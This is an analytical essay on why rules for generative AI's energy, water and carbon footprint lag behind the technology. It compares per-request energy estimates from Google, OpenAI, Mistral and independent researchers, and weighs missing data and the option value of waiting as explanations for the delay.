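# Why regulation of generative AI's environmental footprint lags: missing data, distant risks and fast technical change

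## What the footprint is, what rules exist and what counts as lag

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video from instructions in ordinary language. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. People use it through a phone or a browser, but the computation happens in data centres, which are buildings full of servers that draw electricity, give off heat and often need water for cooling. The environmental footprint of generative AI is the electricity, greenhouse gas emissions, water, materials and waste attributable to making and running these systems.

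Older laws on air, water and energy apply to data centres as they do to other industrial sites, but few rules target the footprint of AI itself. In *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation*, Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) compared eleven jurisdictions and found that very few require data centres or AI developers to disclose their energy use or environmental impact, let alone limit it.

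### Where the footprint arises

Part of the footprint arises before any model exists. Chip factories, mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, use a lot of water and specialised chemicals, and China dominates the mining and refining of the metals. *Le coût environnemental de l'intelligence artificielle* (Obono, 2026), a communication to the French National Assembly, attributes about 25% of the digital sector's carbon footprint to manufacturing worldwide and 50% in France, where low-carbon electricity reduces the share that comes from use. These figures cover all digital equipment. Manufacturing's share for AI servers alone is less certain because their working life is poorly documented, though practitioners told Obono that firms are replacing them faster and faster.

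Training, the next stage, is the computation that produces a model. It is a heavy, continuous load that lasts weeks or months, and the developer can, in principle, schedule it. For one model from the French company Mistral, Obono gives 20,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Inference is the computation a model does each time somebody uses it. Each request takes little energy, but the number of requests is very large.

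Which of the two has the larger footprint depends on how "training" is defined. Obono calls the share of training decisive, while Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that the final training run took only 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and research and development took 64.5%. A computing budget is an imperfect proxy for energy, but both claims can hold if "training" includes all the experiments and discarded versions that precede a release. A law that requires developers to report "training energy" without defining it could therefore cover most of their consumption or only a small part.

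Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so they need cooling, which uses more electricity, water or both. Power stations also use water, which many counts leave out. Emissions depend on how the power stations generate electricity. According to *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), a report by Arcep, the French regulator of telecoms, post and press distribution, the average carbon intensity of electricity in 2024 was 17.6 times as high in Poland as in France. At those averages, the electricity for the same training run on the same machines would cause 17.6 times as many emissions in Poland as in France.

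Engineers summarise the efficiency of a data centre with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) concerns energy, and water usage effectiveness (WUE) concerns water:

PUE = total energy of the data centre ÷ energy of its computing equipment

WUE = litres of water the data centre uses ÷ kilowatt-hours of computing energy

A PUE of 1.0 is the ideal, with no energy going to cooling, lighting or losses. A site whose servers use 100 gigawatt-hours a year, with a PUE of 1.3 and a WUE of 1.0 (the water ratio Google has disclosed, according to Obono), would draw 130 gigawatt-hours and use 100 million litres of water. Neither ratio measures whether the computing was worth doing or whether a leaner model could have done it. PUE can even worsen when total energy use falls. If better software halves the servers' consumption to 50 gigawatt-hours while cooling and other overheads stay at 30, the total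 falls from 130 to 80, but the PUE rises from 1.3 to 1.6.

Life-cycle assessment is broader, an account of impacts from mining and manufacture through use to disposal. For carbon it comes down to one line:

footprint = manufacture + (computing energy × PUE × carbon per unit of electricity) + disposal

To apply this kind of assessment to a single model, the analyst has to assign the model a fair share of the footprint of making and disposing of the servers, because the same machines serve other purposes before, after and often at the same time. Arcep holds that internationally recognised standards for such assessments already exist and now need to be used.

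### How much electricity, and how much of it for AI

Most global figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Its first report on AI, in April 2025, estimated that data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025), covering that report, gave growth of 12% a year over the previous five years. In the April 2026 update, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025, up 17% in a year, and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world demand. Total electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025, even with tightening bottlenecks*. In November 2026, Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) still reported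 a possible doubling by the end of the decade.

One of the IEA's figures looks out of date. Its overview page, *Artificial intelligence*, puts data centres at 1.5% of world electricity demand in both 2024 and 2025. But the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* puts world consumption in 2025 at 28,600 TWh, and the 485 TWh used by data centres is 1.7% of that.

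How much of this is AI? The April 2026 summary has no figure in TWh, only growth rates, but those are enough for a rough answer. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, has consumption tripling between 2025 and 2030 in data centres optimised for AI and growing by 40% in conventional ones. Write A for the AI-optimised centres' use in 2025 and C for that of the conventional ones:

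A + C = 485

3A + 1.4C = 950

This calculation puts the consumption of AI-focused data centres at about 170 TWh in 2025, or 35% of the total for all data centres. Because the inputs are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 30% to 40%. Obono, citing the IEA's 2025 report, puts AI at only about 10% of data centre consumption in 2024. A year's growth does not explain the difference, since the IEA's figure of 50% growth for AI-focused centres in 2025 would put them at about 113 TWh in 2024, still 27% of the total. The lower share probably counts AI as an activity, while the higher one counts everything that happens inside AI-focused data centres, so any figure for "AI's share" needs to specify which it measures.

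Emissions estimates differ even more. The IEA expects data centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, roughly 2% of global electricity-sector emissions. The Shift Project, a French think tank, estimates 400 million tonnes for 2025 and projects between 630 and 920 million for 2030. Some of the difference may arise because the IEA's figure covers electricity, while The Shift Project's covers the whole industry.

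The load is also spread unevenly. The IEA projects that data centres will account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 in the United States, more than half in Japan and up to a fifth in Malaysia. A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI centre can draw more than 100. According to Kauf's slides, 19 of the 21 large AI centres under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. A grid operator or water utility near one of these sites faces a much bigger change than a global share of 2% or 3% would suggest.

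### Kinds of rule

Governments can act on the footprint through disclosure rules, performance standards, siting rules and carbon pricing. Disclosure rules require firms to report figures to an authority or the public. Performance standards set a binding limit or target and let firms decide how to meet it; Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023, for example, capped the PUE of new data centres. Siting rules govern where a data centre may stand and on what conditions. Obono's example of what happens without them is Marseille, where data centres in the port delayed the supply of shore power to ships and the charging of the city's electric buses. Carbon pricing puts a price on each tonne of emissions, usually at the power station, and the data centre's operator pays it through the electricity bill.

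These instruments require different amounts of information. A regulator cannot enforce a limit on a model's energy use without knowing how much energy that model uses. A carbon price requires only power stations' fuel records, although it does not cover water or materials. A planning authority can refuse a site based on the power and water the developer requests. Missing data about AI could therefore explain why some of these rules are absent, but not others.

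Ebert and colleagues distinguish facility-level rules, which apply to a data centre whatever it computes, from model-level rules, which apply to a particular AI model or service wherever it runs. Facility-level rules are much more common, and they are easier to write because a building has an electricity meter and an address. But two data centres can report identical figures under these rules even if one runs an efficient search engine and the other runs reasoning models, which generate long intermediate text before answering and use far more energy per request. A national facility-level rule also misses services that people in the country use but that run in foreign data centres. Model-level rules would cover both cases, but they would require dividing a building's energy use among its tenants and their tasks. The main existing model-level rules are in the European Union's AI Act, whose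 energy provisions are narrow. Obono would go further and have the EU set a maximum footprint for models on its market.

The table gives the main measures in the EU, France, Germany and the United States, along with the first scientific estimate and some non-binding texts.

| Date | Where | Measure | Kind | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | United States | Strubell and colleagues' first published estimate of the energy and emissions of training AI models | Evidence | Model |
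| Late 2021 | France | National AI strategy, with "frugal AI" among its priorities | Policy aim | None |
| 2022 | France | First results of Arcep's collection of environmental data from digital firms | Disclosure | Company |
| 2022 | EU | Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Disclosure | Company |
| 2023 | EU | Energy Efficiency Directive: reporting by data centres of 500 kilowatts or more | Disclosure | Facility |
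| 2023 | Germany | Energy Efficiency Act: ceilings on PUE | Performance standard | Facility |
| June 2024 | EU | AI Act: documentation of training energy for general-purpose models | Disclosure, to authorities | Model |
| 2024 | EU | Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive | Due diligence | Company |
| January 2025 | United States | Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure | Siting | Facility |
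| July 2025 | United States | Revocation of Executive Order 14141 | Repeal | Facility |
| 2025 | EU | General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: documentation of inference computing | Voluntary disclosure | Model |
| December 2025 | EU | Agreement to narrow the reporting and due diligence directives | Partial repeal | Company |
| January 2026 | California | AB 2013: public summaries of training data, without energy or computing | Disclosure | Model |
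| April 2026 | France | Opinion of the National Assembly's European affairs committee | Non-binding | Model and facility |
| May 2026 | France | Arcep's nine recommendations | Non-binding | Model and facility |
| Second half of 2026 | EU | Planned review of the Digital Decade programme | Review | None |

### What counts as lag

Regulatory lag is the time between evidence of a possible harm and a binding rule that addresses it, but people can disagree about both dates. After the 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues, the EU took about four years to require reports from data centres and five to require any documentation of a model's training energy. A binding limit on a model's footprint was still missing in April 2026, when Obono was asking for one. However, 2019 is a debatable starting point because that year's models were research tools with few users, and the paper at first alerted other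 AI researchers, not legislators.

The lag is shorter if it is measured from the growth in demand. The EU adopted the AI Act only nineteen months after the release of ChatGPT, which is quick for a major statute, though this was partly luck, because the European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, before the boom. But by that measure, a delay also counts as slow sooner, because demand grows so fast. Data centres' consumption was growing by 12% a year before 2025, a rate at which it doubles in about six years. The IEA projects that consumption by AI-focused centres will triple by 2030, which implies growth of nearly 25% a year and a doubling in a little over three years. On that projection, a legislature that takes five years over a rule would be regulating three times the consumption it set out to regulate.

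A third way to judge lag is to compare environmental rules for AI with other AI rules, which differ more in content than in timing. The AI Act imposes binding duties on safety, transparency and fundamental rights, but Obono finds that it gives the environment only a marginal place. California requires developers to describe their training data but, as Ebert and colleagues note, does not require them to disclose energy or computing. Comparing rules for the same technology holds its speed of change roughly constant, so this comparison is more useful than the other two for testing why environmental rules in particular lag. None of the three can show whether a lag is a mistake, because a government may benefit from waiting until it knows more.

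### Three explanations and who offers them

For her communication of 8 April 2026, Obono, a member of the left-wing party La France insoumise, heard from Arcep, ADEME (the ecological transition agency) and four outside experts. Inria, the national research institute for digital science, sent written evidence. Arcep published its own report in May 2026. These sources give two of the three usual explanations for the lag.

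One reason regulation lags is that regulators lack reliable, comparable data on generative AI's footprint, so they cannot set or enforce a limit. Everyone Obono heard from raised this lack of data, and Arcep reports that 84% of AI models come with no environmental information.

Another argument is that the harms are delayed and uncertain, while a rule immediately imposes costs on firms and voters who can object. This argument comes from climate policy in general. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, spoke in 2015 of a "tragedy of the horizon". Obono does not include it in a list of difficulties that covers data, the choice of metric and Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers.

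The remaining explanation is that the technology changes so fast that a fixed rule may be obsolete by the time it applies. Inria told Obono that laws and standards struggle to keep up with a technology that develops very quickly and needs no authorisation to reach the market. Ebert and colleagues make the same complaint about the law on data centres and models.

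## The first explanation: regulators lack reliable numbers

Suppose a legislature wants to cap the electricity a chatbot may use per request at 1 watt-hour (Wh), about what a 10-watt bulb uses in six minutes. It needs to know how much services use now, because a cap far above that level would change nothing and one far below it would shut services down. Inspectors enforcing the cap need a test that gives the same result whoever runs it. A company that fails the test can also challenge the cap in court, where a limit based on guesses would be hard to defend.

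Regulators have no agreed baseline or test for generative AI. ADEME told Obono that assessing the impacts of AI models is technically possible, but that the main companies disclose too little for anyone to quantify them precisely. Inria added that a figure for one kind of request on one system is a poor guide to others, because the energy used by a simple text request and by one that generates images can differ by several orders of magnitude. Existing figures differ by factors of ten or more, often because they measure different things.

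### From a server to a footprint

Estimating one request's footprint takes two steps beyond the life-cycle formula for carbon. The first is to calculate computing energy by multiplying the equipment's power by its running time, as Kim, Yoo and Chung (2025) explain in *Toward Sustainable Generative AI*, a review of measurement methods. The second is to divide the emissions by the number of requests in that time. Every term involves a choice, and some of these choices change the estimate a great deal.

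Energy per request depends heavily on how busy the server is. A language model generates its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), and a server usually works on a batch of many people's answers at once. For example, a server with eight AI chips might draw 7 kilowatts and generate 2,000 tokens a second across its whole batch (illustrative but realistic numbers). A 300-token answer then takes up 0.15 seconds of the server's time and uses 0.29 Wh, or 0.32 Wh with a PUE of 1.1. If the server has few requests and generates only 200 tokens a second at the same power, the same answer uses 3.2 Wh.

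This is a large part of why published figures for Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download, differ so much. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) lists two measurements under realistic load, 0.04 and 0.05 Wh per request, and its own simulation gives 0.09 Wh. The AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that runs the model without batches, gives about 1.01 Wh. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates 1.10 Wh. Under a cap of 1 Wh per request, the model would pass on three of these figures and fail on two.

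The analyst then has to decide which equipment to count. Kim and colleagues describe a trade-off between software that reads sensors on the chips, which can assign energy to a component but misses some of the load, and a building's main meter, which captures the whole load but cannot show which task used it. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by the median text prompt to Google's assistant, Gemini, with both a narrow and a broad boundary. They got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres. The broad count, across all the data centres, came to 0.24 Wh, made up of 0.14 Wh for the chips, 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 for idle machines on standby, and 0.02 for cooling and other overheads.

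Requests are hard to count consistently. A question to a chatbot is one request, but an AI agent, which works through a task in steps, calls the model several times for one instruction. Ritchie reports in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that, in the IEA's method, an agent's task involves four to six calls in sequence. A company that counts every call will report lower average electricity use per request than one that counts every instruction, even if both use the same amount of electricity.

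Carbon intensity varies between countries even more than the gap between Poland and France suggests. Kausar, Latif and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Climate Risk of Generative AI*, put India's at almost 36 times Norway's. The figure also depends on the accounting method. The location-based method uses the emissions of the local grid, while the market-based method credits a company for the clean electricity it buys under contract. For Google in 2024, the location-based figure is 345 grams per kilowatt-hour and the market-based figure is 94. Elsworth and colleagues use the market-based method and estimate 0.03 grams of CO2 equivalent per prompt, including a share of the emissions from manufacturing the hardware. The location-based method would give about 0.09 grams for the same prompt.

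To include training, Kim and colleagues suggest dividing its emissions among all the requests the model will ever answer, but nobody knows that number until the model is retired. Ritchie cites a reported 0.31 TWh for training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That would add 0.4 Wh to each request if the model answered 772 billion of them, the number Jegham and colleagues estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025, and 4 Wh if it answered a tenth as many. Even the lower figure is more than Google's total for a prompt. Counting failed runs and experiments would multiply either figure by about twelve, if OpenAI's 2024 computing budget is representative.

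The footprint of manufacturing is even harder to measure. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) acknowledges that no reliable life-cycle inventory of AI chips exists yet, so the underlying study had to approximate the impact of making them, which is a significant part of the total.

### What the companies have disclosed

Google's disclosure, from August 2025, is the most detailed on energy. It covers only text prompts and leaves out training, data storage, outside networks and users' devices. Elsworth and colleagues calculated its "median" by working out the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranking the models by that average, and taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt. They chose a median because a small share of prompts, some with very long answers, use a disproportionate amount of energy. The figure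 is a fair description of a typical prompt, but a regulator who multiplied it by the number of prompts would probably underestimate the total.

The paper's water figure, 0.26 millilitres per prompt, covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use. Jegham and colleagues put power stations' water use at an average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour in the United States. At that rate, they would add about 0.75 millilitres per prompt, bringing the total to nearly four times what Google reports.

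OpenAI's figure comes from a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh and 0.000085 gallons (0.3 millilitres) of water (quoted in Willison, 2025). Altman gave no method and did not specify which models or equipment the average covers. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025), last updated in June 2026, does not repeat his number. It cites an outside estimate of 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o by the research group Epoch AI and acknowledges that OpenAI has not yet published energy benchmarks for its proprietary models.

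Mistral instead published a life-cycle assessment, which the consultancy Carbone 4 carried out with ADEME's support. Obono's carbon and water totals for training a Mistral model come from this study of Mistral Large 2. Mistral labels them the footprint of training, but they also cover eighteen months of use, up to January 2025. TechSpot reports that training and use together caused 85.5% of the emissions, but doesn't give separate figures for each.

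Mistral reports that a 400-token answer emits 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and consumes 45 millilitres of water. The emissions figure is location-based and includes the manufacture of servers. Mistral gives no figure in watt-hours, and nobody can calculate one without knowing where the servers were. Using the carbon intensities in Kausar and colleagues' paper, if all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the answer would have used 3 Wh on the average American grid and 22 Wh on the French one.

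Mistral's 1.14 grams is almost forty times Google's 0.03. Calculating Google's figure on a location basis reduces the ratio to about twelve. The remaining difference could reflect a less efficient service, a dirtier grid, longer answers or a fuller count of hardware, but the two disclosures do not contain enough information to separate these causes. A buyer who chose Gemini over Mistral based on these figures might be right, but the figures alone would not fully justify the choice.

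### Estimates from outside

Researchers without access to a company's meters have to infer how much energy its models use. Jegham and colleagues took public data on how fast 30 commercial models respond, assumed the hardware each one runs on, and multiplied time by power. For large models they assumed a server of eight chips working on eight requests at once, so they assigned each request an eighth of the server's power. The estimate would halve if the server handled sixteen requests at the same speed, and double if it handled four. In some cases they also had to infer the generation of chip from how slowly a model answered.

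They estimate that GPT-4o uses 0.42 Wh for a short exchange with a 300-token answer and 1.21 Wh for a medium one, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 uses 21.4 Wh for a medium exchange and 39.2 Wh for a long one. These estimates leave out training, manufacture and idle chips. They calculate that GPT-4o would use between 0.39 and 0.46 TWh in 2025.

Oviedo and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, instead simulated 10,000 combinations of answer length, server power and PUE for large public models under heavy load. Their median is 0.31 Wh per request, with half of requests between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For answers of around 5,000 tokens, which are common with reasoning models, the median rises to 3.91 Wh. The researchers argue that tests on lightly loaded servers have overstated energy use by a factor of 4 to 20. Microsoft has an obvious interest in low figures, but the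 Llama measurements under realistic load support their argument.

Their paper also shows how misleading the median energy per request can be. At the median of 0.31 Wh, a billion requests a day would need 0.31 gigawatt-hours. The full simulation gives 0.7 gigawatt-hours, because long answers pull the mean above the median and the fleet needs spare machines and networking. If a tenth of the requests are long, the total is 1.7 gigawatt-hours.

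| Source | Per request | What it describes | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues (Google) | 0.24 Wh; 0.03 g CO2e; 0.26 mL | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Training, outside networks, water at power stations |
| Altman (OpenAI) | 0.34 Wh; 0.3 mL | "Average" ChatGPT query, June 2025 | No method or boundary |
| Mistral AI | 1.14 g CO2e; 45 mL | 400-token answer | No energy figure |
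| Jegham and colleagues | 0.42 Wh | 300-token answer from GPT-4o | Hardware and batch size assumed |
| Oviedo and colleagues | 0.31 Wh | Median request to a large model | Simulation of public models |

The energy figures for a short text exchange agree fairly well. Four of the five rows fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, as does Epoch AI's estimate. This weakens the case that no baseline exists, at least for the simplest use of a chatbot. A legislature that wanted to cap only short text answers could start from about 0.3 Wh. The disagreement is over how much energy a whole service uses.

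### ChatGPT's electricity: 0.3 or 16 terawatt-hours

Ebert and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion requests a day and another, also from outside the company, that OpenAI's GPT-5 uses 18 Wh on average for a medium-length prompt of 1,000 tokens. Using this figure and then Altman's gives two annual totals:

2.5 billion × 18 Wh × 365 = 16.4 TWh

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh × 365 = 0.31 TWh

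By Ebert and colleagues' figure for an average American home, the first would supply about 1.6 million homes and the second about 30,000.

Most of the fifty-fold gap may reflect different kinds of use rather than a disagreement about measurement. Altman's figure is an average across the requests people sent ChatGPT in mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out. The 18 Wh figure is for a longer exchange with a model that can reason at length, and the first calculation applies it to every request, including simple ones such as asking for a synonym.

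Jegham and colleagues use one method throughout, so their figures allow a rough check. A medium exchange with GPT-4o uses 2.9 times as much energy as a short one, and switching to the reasoning model o3 at medium length multiplies the energy by another 17.6. The combined increase is a factor of 51, so length and reasoning could account for nearly all of the gap. In Oviedo and colleagues' simulation, however, long answers use only 13 times as much energy as ordinary ones. If that is right, assumptions about hardware and batches would have to explain the remaining factor of about four.

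The true total depends on how many requests involve long reasoning. If one in ten uses 18 Wh and the rest use 0.34 Wh each, the average is 2.1 Wh and the annual total is 1.9 TWh. Scaling up Oviedo and colleagues' scenario, in which a tenth of requests are long, gives about 1.6 TWh. The two estimates are close despite resting on different assumptions, so a total of one or two terawatt-hours for 2025 seems more plausible than either extreme. But the one-in-ten share is a guess, and a regulator would need the real share from OpenAI.

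Heavy users make the total harder to estimate. Willison reports that Simon Couch, who uses a coding agent heavily, estimates a day of this work to be equivalent to about 4,400 typical queries. At that rate, a few hundred thousand people like Couch would use as much in a day as a billion typical queries.

### Wrong numbers in a parliamentary document

In April 2026, Obono's communication to the French National Assembly gave the energy use of a median Gemini request as 2.4 Wh and dated Google's study to the summer of 2024. Google's figure is 0.24 Wh, and its study appeared in August 2025. The communication cites a company statement reported in the trade press. The most likely cause of the energy error is a misplaced decimal point, though Kausar and colleagues also list an approximate 2.4 Wh for Gemini Pro. Their paper is also inconsistent, since one table puts text models between 1.8 and 4.5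 Wh per query, while the emissions in another imply about 18 Wh.

The communication's OpenAI figure is wrong too. A footnote attributes a figure of 10 Wh per request to Altman, about thirty times the 0.34 Wh he wrote. Yet the main text's total for ChatGPT, 884 megawatt-hours a day, fits his real figure. At 0.34 Wh per request, it corresponds to 2.6 billion requests a day, close to the usual estimate, whereas at 10 Wh it would mean only 88 million. Whoever calculated the total probably used the right number, and the wrong one got into the footnote afterwards. The communication also assigns all of Mistral's totals to training, an easy mistake given Mistral's own heading.

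Errors run in the other direction as well. ITPro, a British trade publication, gave Altman's figure as 0.034 Wh, ten times too low.

These mistakes matter because Obono wants the EU to set a maximum footprint for models. A cap of 1 Wh per request, for example, would not affect Gemini's median prompt, which already uses much less. But a legislator relying on the communication would expect that cap to force Google to cut Gemini's energy use by more than half.

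The episode is mixed evidence that missing data hold up regulation, though. Google's paper had been public for more than seven months, so anyone could have looked up the correct number. But French legislators had no official register against which their staff could check a figure from the press. Arcep's *Où se cachent les impacts environnementaux de l’IA ?*, a summary of its 2026 recommendations, calls for something similar, with public authorities collecting and publishing AI's environmental data.

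### AI inside search and office software

Requests to a chatbot are at least separate from requests to other services, but much generative AI now runs inside products that people already used, such as the AI Overviews in Google's search results and Microsoft's Copilot in search and office programs. Gauthier Roussilhe, an independent researcher, told Obono that a search with an AI layer may use five to ten times as much energy as a conventional one, though the figure varies widely between methods.

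AI's share of the energy used by a search is hard to isolate because one search can involve an index lookup, a choice of advertisements and sometimes a summary by a language model. Google may also store results and reuse them when someone else asks the same thing. An analyst then has to decide whether to assign a summary's energy to the first search or divide it among all the searches that use it. Office software raises a similar problem because a document assistant can call a model to make suggestions without being asked, and a count of users' requests would miss those calls.

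Ebert and colleagues try to put a bound on the energy used by Google searches. If each of the roughly 5 trillion searches in 2025 had used 0.24 Wh, Google's figure for a Gemini prompt, the total would have been 1.2 TWh. In 2009 there were 792 billion searches at 0.3 Wh each, or 0.24 TWh. Ebert and colleagues call the increase six-fold, but their inputs give a five-fold increase. The estimate is rough because not every search triggers a model, and Google's figure is for the Gemini assistant, which may use different models from the search engine.

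The unexplained part is much larger than search. Ritchie cites a figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025 from the IEA's 2026 report, close to the roughly 170 TWh that the agency's growth rates imply. Ten billion text requests a day, at a generous 1 Wh each, would use 3.65 TWh a year, or about 2% of the 155 TWh. Even the high estimate for ChatGPT would be only 11%. The rest must go to training, image and video generation, agents, search, advertising, social media feeds and business software, but companies do not publish the breakdown. The IEA can estimate the total without it, from server shipments and the power the servers draw. But a regulator that capped the energy used for every chatbot answer would not affect most of AI's electricity use.

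The companies themselves can produce better numbers. To get their figure for Gemini, Elsworth and colleagues matched each model behind the assistant to the computing jobs and machines that ran it, then took readings from those machines' power supplies. In principle, Google could do the same for AI Overviews, but an inspector with only the building's electricity meter could not. How far trade secrecy keeps such records from regulators is a separate question.

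### What should follow from better data

If missing numbers are the main obstacle, rules should appear first where measurement is easy. That fits the record so far, since most existing rules apply to data centres and few to models. Governments that collect good data early should also be among the first to set limits. These would include the EU, which has a database of data centres, and France, where Arcep already gathers figures from digital firms.

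*Will businesses or laws and regulations ever prioritise environmental sustainability*, a blog post from around 2023 by Duke University and the OECD's AI policy site, already argued that the industry had to establish standard reporting before anyone could properly compare models' carbon footprints. It suggested starting with the training hardware, its power, and the duration and location of training.

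A lack of data can explain why a government has not capped a model's energy use, because a cap needs a baseline. But it is a poor reason for not requiring companies to report that use, because their reports would provide the baseline. A reporting duty does need a common definition of a request and a common boundary, or companies will file figures as hard to compare as Google's and Mistral's. That justifies some delay while experts agree on a method, but not an indefinite one, because both companies have already chosen a boundary and published results.

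This explanation can be tested against the record. If it is right, governments should set binding limits within the few years that legislation normally takes once their regulators obtain comparable figures for AI services. If a government has had such figures for that long and still sets no limit, something other than missing data is holding it back.

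## The second explanation: the harms are delayed and uncertain

A government with perfect figures for AI's electricity use might still put off acting. Most of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades after a power station emits it, and nobody knows how much electricity AI will use in ten years. A rule, however, costs companies money from the day it applies.

When harms are delayed and uncertain, waiting to regulate may be reasonable, because a government that acts later will know more and make fewer mistakes. Politicians may also neglect distant harms because their voters live now, which would explain the delay without justifying it. Neither argument applies well to harms that people already notice, such as strain on a town's water or grid, which have prompted laws of their own.

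### What a government gains by waiting

The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by postponing a costly decision until more is known. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) helped introduce the idea to environmental economics, where it is usually called quasi-option value. It arises only when outcomes are uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and there is a chance to learn more by waiting.

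The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that could be cleared for farming. Clearing it later is worth 140 whatever it holds. Keeping it is worth 320 if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as rare genetic material, but only 60 if it doesn't. An owner who waits can find out what the forest holds before choosing. An owner who clears it today can never get the 320, and one who commits today to keeping it forever may get only 60.

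The same reasoning applies to a rule on AI. Suppose a rule would cost 10, in any unit, and would prevent a harm of 40, but there is only a 30% chance that the harm is real. Acting now costs 10. Never acting costs 12 on average (0.3 × 40). A government that waits, learns the truth and regulates only if it needs to will pay, on average:

0.3 × (10 + L)

L is the part of the harm that the delay locks in. If L is 10, waiting costs 6 and is the cheapest choice. If L is 30, waiting costs 12, no better than never acting, and the government should have regulated at once. Waiting and acting now cost the same when L is about 23.

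All this assumes that the government learns something while it waits. If it learns nothing, it faces the same choice later, with part of the harm already locked in. With L at 10, regulating late costs 13 on average (10 for the rule plus 0.3 × 10) and never regulating still costs 12, so acting now is cheapest, at 10.

A government can't be sure it will learn the truth about these harms in time. The more harm a delay locks in, the higher the chance of learning in time must be to justify waiting.

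| Harm locked in by delay (L) | Average cost of waiting if the truth comes out | Chance of learning the truth at which waiting beats acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | More than 1 in 3 |
| 20 | 9 | More than 2 in 3 |
| 30 | 12 | None |

The argument for delay therefore depends on collecting data. With L at 10, learning the truth saves 4 compared with acting now, so a reporting duty that settled the question would be worth up to 4. A government that postpones both a limit and the reports that would show whether it needs one cannot use option value to justify the delay, unless someone else is gathering the data. The OECD likewise argues that there is nothing to gain from delay if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

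The example also assumes a probability of 30%, when nobody knows the real figure. The OECD thinks the method still helps when nobody can put a probability on the outcomes, provided that waiting might reveal one. Few studies have tried to measure how much difference the method makes in practice. One of them, by Bulte and colleagues, found that option value justified keeping more of Costa Rica's tropical forest, but that it mattered considerably less than valuing the forest correctly. If AI is similar, the value a government puts on a tonne of carbon or a litre of scarce water may matter more than the timing of its rules.

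A bigger difficulty with using this argument against regulation is that Arrow and Fisher were concerned with irreversible development. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that they assumed information arrives over time, whatever anyone decides about the development, and concluded that the chance of learning strengthens the case for postponing it. For AI, the development is the data centre, so a government that applied their conclusion literally would postpone construction and might regulate straight away.

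To use their argument against regulation, an opponent has to show that a rule is also hard to reverse. Its effects sometimes are. A company that has replaced its cooling system to comply can't get the money back if the government later repeals the rule, and a company that has built abroad instead may not return. But governments have had little trouble undoing the rules themselves. The United States, for example, revoked its executive order on AI infrastructure after six months.

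The assumption that information arrives with time also only partly holds for AI. Regulators can learn some things, such as how many people will use AI agents, only as companies build and sell those agents, which is a reason to allow some building. Other facts, such as how much energy an existing service uses, are already in the companies' records, and regulators won't learn them by waiting unless somebody requires the companies to report them.

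### The internet that was going to use half the grid

The best evidence for caution is that people have predicted runaway electricity use by computers before and been badly wrong. In 1999 the consultants Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* called "Dig More Coal—The PCs Are Coming". *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, quotes their estimates that the internet used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and chips together used about 13%. They thought it reasonable to project that the digital economy would use half the grid's electricity within a decade.

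Koomey (2000), in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'*, checked Mills's inputs on behalf of the US Department of Energy. Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its monitor draw 1,000 watts, but measurements gave 150 to 200. The large errors ranged from a factor of four to a factor of twenty-five, and all of them overstated electricity use. Koomey estimated that office, telecommunications and network equipment, including the electricity used to make it, accounted for about 3% of the national total. American electricity sales had also grown by 2.1% a year since 1995, down from 2.6% a year in the decade before. By 2010, data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity, according to slides from a conference of NASEO, the association of American state energy officials. Data centres are only part of the digital economy, but their share was far below half.

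Mills was arguing against climate policy. He told a committee of the House of Representatives in February 2000 that the digital economy needed a growing supply of cheap electricity, and that this need conflicted with policies inspired by the Kyoto Protocol. The Greening Earth Society, which published his original report, was an offshoot of a coal industry association, according to Koomey. An inflated forecast can therefore be as useful to opponents of regulation as to its supporters.

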